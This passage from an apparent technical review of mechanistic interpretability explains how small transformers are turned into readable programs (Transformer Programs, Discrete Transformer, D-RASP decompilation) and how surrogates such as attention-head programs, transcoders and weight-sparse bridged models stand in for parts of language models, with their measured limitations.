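The method also worked on some real text. At labelling names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a Transformer Program reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1. A standard transformer reached 70.5, and a baseline that gave each word its most common label reached 66.2.

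The code is easy to follow line by line, but the algorithm can still be obscure. A program that sorted short lists had about 300 lines and relied on many rules of thumb. One head attended to a 1 when the program filled early positions and to a 4 when it filled later ones, which made those digits more likely there. A handwritten RASP solution needs two layers with one attention head, whereas the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each.

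### Errors in the learned programs

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks. They scored complete answers as well as individual symbols, and the two scores sometimes differed greatly. The table gives results for the best program on four of the tasks.

| Task | Symbols correct | Complete answers correct |
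|---|---|---|
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even a perfect score on complete answers could mislead. One program had to report how often each symbol in a string occurs, and it got every test string right. A logic solver then found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4. The readable code showed why. The program counts seven correctly but answers six, because no training example had required the answer "seven" and its classifier has no such label. This suggested adding training examples with larger counts. After Lee and colleagues did so, five retrained networks answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

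The bracket programs were harder to repair. Six-layer networks did little better, and the best programs still failed on some strings of the length used in training.

The programs for ranking symbols run to more than 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain single errors in them. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program correctly counted four 4s, but its classifier used that count to lower the score of 3, the right answer for second place, much more than the score of 4. As a result, the program listed 4 twice. Lee and colleagues did not recover the overall ranking algorithm, which tracing an error like this doesn't reveal.

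They also found that a good solution can disappear when the blended choices become discrete. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. The Python code exactly describes the final discrete network, which may behave quite differently from the blended network that preceded it.

### The Discrete Transformer

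Transformer Programs mostly handle categories and counts. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) adapts the design to arithmetic. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of single numbers. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. Very small MLPs do all other computation, each typically reading two numbers and returning one. Training again starts with blended choices, and the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

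Each part then needs its own extraction method. For an attention head, a program tests whether the head always attends a fixed number of positions back, and whether it always selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each small MLP, the program finds a formula by symbolic regression, as MIPS does. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula.

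In one task the network had to report whether the last two bits differ. The extracted code was full of untidy decimals, but it simplified to

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs had an accuracy that rounded to 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They scored 98% on balanced brackets, a task MIPS had failed, but only 67% on binary division by three and 2% on simulating a magnetic force. The method also handled two tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules don't fit the operators available to symbolic regression, so these results come from problems that suit the method.

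Some programs also depend on the length of the training inputs, which was normally ten. The running-total program adds the previous total to the number exactly nine positions back, which is always the next number to add when the input has ten numbers. If the input had eleven, the next number would be ten positions back, and the program would add the wrong one.

### Explaining a different network

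In both papers, the model is trained directly on the task rather than distilled from another network. Friedman and colleagues state that they want to design a more interpretable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one. The programs in both papers therefore describe only the restricted networks and don't show how an ordinary transformer with the same accuracy works.

A researcher could turn either design into a surrogate by training it on the target model's outputs instead of the correct answers. They would still need to check the resulting program against the target, first on new inputs and then with interchange interventions.

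An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why those checks would matter. Their network normally finds the larger of the last two numbers by arithmetic in an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, the network learned an attention head that copies the larger number instead. They present this as a way to control which algorithm the network learns. When someone uses a student to explain a target, the restrictions on the student can therefore determine which algorithm it learns, even when the data stay the same.

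Disagreement with the target would also be hard to interpret. For many tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand but training failed to find one, so a poor match might reflect the difficulty of training rather than anything about the target. Some tasks are also hard to express in the language. A handwritten solution by Lee and colleagues for adding numbers of up to n digits needs n + 2 layers, because a carry may have to pass through every column.

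### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite an ordinary transformer's weights as a program. This ties the program more closely to the target than a separately trained student would be. Their language, D-RASP, replaces RASP's yes-or-no selections with numerical scores, which a softmax converts into attention weights, as in a real transformer.

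The first obstacle is layer normalisation, the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream before a component reads it. It subtracts the average of a vector x and divides by a measure of its spread:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, changing one part of the stream alters the effect of every other part. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a learned constant:

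(x − mean) · γ′ + β

The operation is now linear, so a researcher can follow each part of the stream separately. The researcher continues only if the network still behaves almost as it did before.

The next step is an exact translation. At the first layer, the residual stream is E·token + P·pos, where E and P convert the symbol and its position into vectors. With Q and K as the head's query and key matrices, an attention score is

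(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of a symbol or position in the query with a symbol or position in the key. Each term becomes one select operation with its own matrix. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for symbols and positions, not unnamed hidden units. For example, an entry might show how strongly a closing bracket attends to an opening one.

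Later layers repeat the expansion for every route that information can take through the network. With four heads per layer and the MLPs split into separate functions of each input, the number of variables grows tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer can pair any of 2,000 variables with any other, so that layer alone has 16 million select operations. The complete translation of a four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines.

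Huang and colleagues never write all of these lines out. They first prune connections between whole components, then expand what is left into separate routes and prune again, and finally prune the individual select operations. Every connection has a gate. When a gate closes, a fixed vector replaces the signal, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and the fixed vectors to minimise

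KL(original ‖ pruned) + λ · (number of connections)

A larger λ gives a shorter program that may match the network less well. The researchers try many values of λ and choose the shortest program whose output matches the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

Finally, they tried to replace the learned matrices and functions with named operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". They succeeded for 34% of select operations and 19% of elementwise operations. The rest remain as tables of numbers or small neural networks, which a person has to interpret from examples. On average the substitutions didn't reduce the match, but two programs fell below the 90% threshold. A program for counting from one number to another fell from 94% to 86%, and one for taking three interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%.

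A successful match shows that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the network's answers. It doesn't prove that the removed parts did nothing, because a network can contain backups, and the fixed vectors may compensate for some of what pruning removed.

### Programs from networks that generalise

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, then tested them on lengths up to 150. They ran the decompiler on the full range. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network worked on the longer inputs, and they decompiled a network for each of the eight. At least one network also worked on the longer inputs for 14 of the 17 formal languages, and they decompiled networks for nine of those.

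The network with the 16,201,616-line translation had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced its program to three lines that compute each character's share and choose the largest, as the RASP example does. A one-layer network trained on the same task had a 56-line translation, which reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

Another network copied lists in which no item occurs twice. Its program first stores the previous item at each position. When copying the list 14, 23, 6, 9, it continues after 23 by finding the earlier position whose stored item is 23 and outputting the item there, which is 6. Researchers call an attention head that performs this lookup an induction head, and had already proposed that transformers copy such lists this way. The program needs only one select operation for the lookup, whereas a circuit diagram would need a separate connection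 for every position where 23 might appear.

### The depth-four bracket program

For brackets of one type nested up to four deep, the extracted program has four lines. With clearer variable names, it is:

```python
shares = aggregate(everywhere, token)
scores = elementwise(shares)            # a learned function
logits = project(scores, same_symbol)
allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

The program predicts which symbols may come next. Its first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and a marker that appears once, at the start of every string. The second line turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol, and the last two lines convert the scores into predictions.

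Averaging gives only the depth divided by the length of the string, so the program uses the marker to account for the length. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length, counting the marker itself. The program can therefore compare the difference between the two bracket shares with four times the marker's share. The length cancels out, so this compares the depth with four, and the program doesn't need any information about position.

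| String so far | Marker's share | Share of `(` | Share of `)` | Difference | Limit | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | `(` or the end |
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 | `(` or `)` |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | `)` |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 4/5 | `(` or the end |

An opening bracket may follow if the difference is below the limit, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

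The final program matched the network on 99% of test inputs. However, its second line is still a small neural network, because the decompiler found no library operation to replace it. Huang and colleagues inferred the comparison with the limit from the line's outputs on sample inputs. The rule in the table is therefore a hypothesis about what that line computes.

The network also made mistakes on 1.7% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols, whereas an exact version of the rule would make none. One likely reason is that the shares become harder to tell apart in long strings. After 150 brackets, a change of one level in depth alters the difference between the shares by only 1/151, or about 0.7%. A complete account of this network would have to include its limited precision in applying the rule.

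The program extracted for the running example, brackets nested up to two deep, is less tidy. It has nine lines and matches its network on every test input. Its attention head gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the program computes a weighted share of each instead of its actual proportion, and the later lines correct for this. A simpler program exists for this language, but this network evidently doesn't use it.

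### Networks that resisted decompilation

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues could not decompile networks that failed on longer inputs. They see this as a finding about the networks. Earlier theoretical work suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have short RASP programs. On this view, a network that fails to generalise probably relies on a complicated set of heuristics, so there is no short program to find.

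Some of Huang and colleagues' evidence supports this. They saved several versions of one list-copying network during training. They could decompile the finished network, which got 99.1% of lists right at the longest lengths, but not a late version that got 99.9% right at the training lengths and 81% at the longest. Both versions had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. They also pruned the networks that resisted decompilation, keeping the original layer normalisation, and most still needed a large share of their connections.

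But the decompiler also failed on five of the 14 languages that networks did generalise on. All five failures came from replacing layer normalisation with a linear operation. One of the five was the language of brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation worked for depths of two, four and twelve. D-RASP can express a program for depth three, since changing the 4 in the depth-four rule to a 3 is enough. Another was the language of bit strings without three 0s in a row, which requires only a check of the last two symbols. In these cases the network may have used a more complicated method or a simple one that depends on layer normalisation, and the decompiler can't show which. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a short program that depends on layer normalisation but consider this uncommon, which is hard to reconcile with five failures in 14.

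For one of the five languages, the limitation may be RASP itself. In this language, only 2s, in any number, can follow the last 0. Theoretical work predicts that C-RASP, a dialect closely related to D-RASP, cannot express this language. The network still handled every test string of up to 150 symbols correctly.

The range of test inputs also affected the result. A program had to match the network on lengths up to 150, including lengths at which a failing network gives erratic answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage of decompilation, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, on six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor at the longest ones. Three of the six now passed, so their earlier failure did not show that they lacked a simple method for the inputs they had learned to handle. The other three still failed almost completely, which is more consistent with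 their lacking such a method. Huang and colleagues point out that a program that matches only short inputs can't explain why the network fails on long ones.

Their experiment with different random starting weights weakens the link further. They trained ten networks with the same architecture for each of eight tasks, and counted a network as generalising if it scored above 90% at the longest lengths.

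| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying a list in reverse | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Copying a list with no repeated pair | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first two tasks, the method decompiled at least three networks that had not generalised. In the third, it failed to decompile three that had generalised. Generalisation and successful decompilation tend to occur together, since as many networks were decompiled as generalised in each of the other five tasks, but neither guarantees the other.

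A short program may also fail to generalise. The running-total program from the Discrete Transformer is only a few lines long, but it gives wrong answers as soon as the input has eleven numbers instead of ten. An ordinary transformer could learn a similar shortcut. The results therefore support only the conclusion that networks that generalise on these tasks often contain a short D-RASP program. When decompilation fails, the network may have no simple algorithm, or it may have one that this method can't find.

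Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. Adding a normalisation operation to D-RASP would show whether the five resistant languages have short programs. Researchers could also train ordinary transformers to imitate a short program that fails on longer inputs, confirm by intervention that the transformers use it, and run the decompiler on them. If the decompiler recovered the program, its failures on other networks would be more informative.

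These networks were all small, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found induction heads in language models too, and others have begun to write code for their individual attention heads.

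## Stand-ins for parts of a language model

The methods that turn a small transformer into a program don't scale to a language model. In Huang and colleagues' exact translation, the number of variables grew tenfold with each layer. At that rate, translating a 12-layer network would produce two trillion variables. Pruning is unlikely to reduce them to a short program, because a language model uses the same weights to close brackets, recall facts and add numbers.

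Researchers build surrogates for single parts of the model, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. If a surrogate is good, swapping it in for the original part should barely change the model's predictions. A more ambitious option is to train a sparse copy of a whole network, connect it to the original at every layer, and read only the small part of the copy that performs one task.

### Attention heads as Python

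Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict where an attention head attends. Each program takes the text of a sentence and returns a table of predicted attention weights. The method has five steps:

1. **Record.** The target model reads texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the researchers save every head's attention weights.
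2. **Summarise.** For each head, a script keeps the largest 2.5% of the weights and lists them as pairs of tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads.
3. **Write.** Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, receives this summary and writes a Python function. The function can call standard tools for numerical work and grammatical analysis.
4. **Revise.** Claude sees the sentences on which the program did best and worst, and writes a second version.
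5. **Rank.** The researchers score the programs on stories that Claude has not seen and keep the better version.

The score is called intersection over union. If A is the real table of weights and Â the predicted one, it is

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where both sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 20% to the previous token and 10% to the current one, while the program gives everything to the first token. The score for that row is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 54%. Because the weights in each row add up to 1, a score of 70% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

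Hayes and colleagues had Claude write a program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. Many of these programs fitted their own head poorly but another head well, so the researchers pooled them and gave each head the program that matched it best. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, that program had been written for a different head. The main text gives average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. The fourth model, BERT, scored considerably lower, perhaps because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which may make their patterns harder to describe.

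### Replacing the heads

A high score shows only that two tables are similar, so Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the programs could replace the heads. They inserted the predicted tables into the running models, starting with the heads that their programs matched best. When they replaced 25% of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama, average perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16%.

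That figure needs a comparison, because a model may work well without some of its heads. When the researchers gave heads programs of the wrong type, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. Deleting heads was a stricter comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them with the programs, whatever share of heads was tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

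Hayes and colleagues think the first heads replaced are largely attention sinks. These heads direct most of their attention to one uninformative token, usually the first, and contribute little to the output. A program for such a head is easy to write and scores well, so the heads that matter least tend to rank highest.

The same problem affects their results on six multiple-choice tests. The models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced by programs, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But the models did about equally well when the heads were deleted instead, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the tests mainly show that many heads are dispensable. The better evidence for the programs comes from heads whose deletion harms performance.

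Even a program that perfectly predicts a head's attention leaves out much of what the head does. The bracket transformer's head, for example, attends equally to every symbol so far, so one line of Python would reproduce its attention table exactly. But the counting depends on the head copying +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and the program leaves out those values. Such a program also reads the text itself, whereas a head in a real model reads activations from earlier layers. A program that calls a grammar tool to find the verb may correctly predict that the head attends to verbs without explaining how the model recognises one.

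### Transcoders

MLP layers are harder to replace with code because they spread many concepts over fewer neurons, which is called superposition. A transcoder counters this with a much wider layer of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later ones. Its features and predicted outputs at layer l are

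aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream that the transcoder reads at layer l, and the encoder Eₗ turns it into feature activations. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each decoder D converts the features of one layer into a contribution to the MLP output of the same or a later layer. With only the last term, Dₗ→ₗ aₗ, the equation would describe an ordinary transcoder.

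Training minimises the squared error between ŷₗ and the real MLP output yₗ, together with a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The second sum runs over all features in all layers. For feature i, aᵢ is its activation and dᵢ is the list of all its decoder weights. The researcher chooses λ and c. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty while leaving just as many features active, by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate.

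Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

Cross-layer features shorten explanations. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented all seven with features in layer 1. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, paths from input to output averaged 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

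The shorter path may also skip steps that the model takes. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a decoder norm only twice as large as one that writes to a single layer, and once tanh has levelled off, the extra decoders add almost nothing to the penalty. A second active feature in a later layer adds up to another λ. The penalty can therefore favour one early feature that produces the final result over two features that compute it in stages. If a bracket network computed the depth in one MLP and checked the limit in the next, the transcoder might represent both steps with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer version hides.

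### The replacement model

Once trained, the transcoder can replace all the MLPs at once, and the result is called the replacement model. Its attention layers work as usual, but errors in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, so errors can accumulate. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59% for its best GPT-2 transcoder.

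A surrogate that so often predicts a different token from the original is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a second version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record the error eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values. The local replacement model then exactly reproduces every output of the original on that prompt.

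With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the least influential parts. With their usual settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

### Why an exact match proves little

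The match is exact because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any value of ŷ. A transcoder with random weights, or one that always outputs zero, would match equally well. Suppose an MLP outputs a single number, which is 5 on the original prompt and falls to 3 when a researcher changes something earlier in the network.

| | On the prompt | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Real MLP | 5 | 3 |
| Good transcoder plus fixed error | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
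| Blank transcoder plus fixed error | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Both surrogates are exact on the prompt, but only the good one predicts the effect of the change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. They add that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still use a different mechanism from the original and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

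The graph is also specific to its prompt. Another prompt has its own error terms and attention weights, and may activate different features even when the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Describing a general mechanism requires grouping features that seem to play the same role, which they did by hand.

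### Testing an attribution graph

For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original model. Their clearest example is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph suggests that the model works along parallel paths:

- On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".
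- On other paths, features for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to a rough total, such as "about 92".
- The last digit and the rough total together select 95.

The researchers then reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features' activations in the original model. The path for the last digit collapsed, while the path for the rough total stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This suggested that the model would double the remaining last digit, but reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 instead of 92, the answer expected from 6 + 6. The graph did predict which part of the answer would change.

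Broader tests gave similar results. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two models diverged considerably over more layers. These comparisons kept the attention weights fixed in both models. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the graphs may be less accurate than they look.

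Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can miss the main step of a computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an induction head attended to that word because the word before it was "Aunt", a step that Huang and colleagues' list-copying program makes explicit. Error terms can also hide part of the computation. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

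Goodfire compared a graph with a mechanism that other researchers had worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should predict a year after 1711. Earlier work had identified neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones for a wide range of starting years. Some features in Goodfire's transcoder had a related role, but one contributed only when the starting year was 11, and another favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. A program read from such features would look more like a list of special cases than a comparison of two numbers. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which may have made the mechanism look more fragmented than it is.

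### Transcoders and sparsified MLPs

Training a transcoder is worthwhile only if it reveals more than the original MLP can. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against a simple alternative, which keeps the MLP's own neurons but sets all except the few dozen most active to zero. This sparsified MLP did badly on its own, but with one linear map trained to correct its output, it preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

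Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of one neuron. These "neuron features" were usually a small minority of features, but they accounted for roughly half or more of feature activity in the later layers.

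The other features had a much weaker connection to the MLP. One test compared Jacobians, which are matrices that describe how the output responds to a small change in each input. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. A transcoder can therefore predict an MLP's output reasonably well without capturing how that output changes with the input, which a causal explanation must capture.

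Random starting weights also affected the result. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder of the same size. That is slightly more than the 20,480 units in the MLP itself, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Any program that uses the unmatched features would depend partly on the starting weights.

Transcoders did have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. The selected feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. They are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases separately or the transcoder creates the distinction.

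Most of their evidence comes from ordinary transcoders, and they tested small changes mathematically rather than by intervening on the models. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid tangled neurons by changing how a network learns. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The network starts dense and becomes sparser during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels,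 which are the individual numbers in the residual stream.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A pruning program learned which neurons and channels to keep, and fixed each of the others at its average value. At the same level of performance, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in comparable dense models. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the network, and removing them badly damaged the network's performance.

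Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so the results don't show how readable a typical circuit is.

The simplest closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
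2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.
3. A positive signal leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative signal leads it to predict a single one.

In RASP, this takes one select operation to find the mark and one aggregate operation to copy its type. The circuit uses nine connections, and its parts have only 41 in total. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that a researcher could discover such a circuit without having the task in mind.

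### The bracket circuit and the long-list attack

Another circuit determines whether a list ends with `]` or `]]`. An early attention head weights every token equally and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. The result is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A later head compares this average with a fixed threshold and promotes `]]` if the average is higher.

The depth-four program that Huang and colleagues extracted also averages over brackets, but it subtracts the closing ones and uses a marker at the start of the string to correct for length. As Gao and colleagues describe it, this circuit does neither. It can distinguish flat from nested lists in the task's examples, but it isn't a general depth counter.

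The circuit therefore suggests two ways to make the model fail. The first is to put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raises the average. With this change, the model wrongly predicted `]]`.

The second is to make a nested list very long. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the list has two opening brackets:

| Tokens so far | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct ending |
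|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/10 = 0.2 | `]]` | `]]` |
| 40 | 2/40 = 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

The numbers are invented, but the real model failed in this way. On long lists, both the full sparse model and the pruned circuit wrongly predicted `]`, and their errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although the researchers had derived the attack entirely from a sparse model.

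The extracted program predicted an error that ordinary test examples had not revealed, in networks whose internals nobody had analyzed, which is impressive. A long list is also a good test because an exact counter would get it right and an uncorrected average would not. However, the shared error doesn't show that the dense models contain the same circuit, because any method whose bracket signal weakens with length could fail in the same way.

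### Bridges to a dense model

Both circuits come from standalone sparse models. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder f, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder applies a linear map, then keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

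Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the activations of the dense and sparse models at bridge i, and let y be the dense model's normal output. The training loss has four parts:

- **Ordinary prediction.** The sparse model learns to predict the next token in its training text.
- **Translation error.** Each bridge learns to predict one model's activations from the other's. The loss is Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)], where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by a measure of the activations' size.
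- **Dense to sparse.** The dense model runs as far as bridge i, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The loss is Σᵢ KL(y, output of the sparse layers after fᵢ(dᵢ)).
- **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes. The loss is Σᵢ KL(y, output of the dense layers after gᵢ(sᵢ)).

The last two parts use hybrid forward passes, in which each model runs some of the layers. With L places to switch between models, there are about 2^L ways to combine the layers. Training uses only the combinations with a single switch, because using all of them would take too much computation.

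In ordinary hidden-state matching, a student can match its teacher's activations with units that don't affect its own output. Hybrid passes address this weakness by requiring the sparse layers to produce the right output from the converted activations. But each pass converts the entire state at one point, on a single input, whereas Wu and colleagues' causal distillation replaces part of the state with its value on another input. The bridge losses don't directly require a single sparse channel to have the same effect as its counterpart in the dense model.

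Gao and colleagues tested this separately by using individual sparse channels to steer the dense model. They chose a channel that seemed important and easy to interpret, and measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt. They multiplied this difference by the channel's weights in the bridge decoder to get a change in the dense model's activations, then added that change at strengths from 0 (no intervention) to 1 (the full difference).

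The first experiment used a four-layer dense model and a sparse channel that represented the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark. Moving the channel toward its value for a single mark steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with one.

In the second experiment, the same dense model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The sparse channel marked lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. Given `return True`, moving the channel toward its value for `while True` made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker.

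These results are good evidence that the sparse channels correspond to directions the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model finds the opening mark with one neuron, identifies its type with another and copies the result with a single head. To test that, a researcher could convert the signal that marks an opening quote, change it in the dense model, and check whether the model's attention moves as the sparse circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues call their two experiments preliminary, and they selected the channels for both by hand.

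### Costs and limits

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Cross-layer transcoders are much more practical. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a chip commonly used for AI.

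Sparse circuits can also be hard to interpret. For harder tasks, some neurons still have several roles. The researchers had to merge a few apparently redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand, and its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

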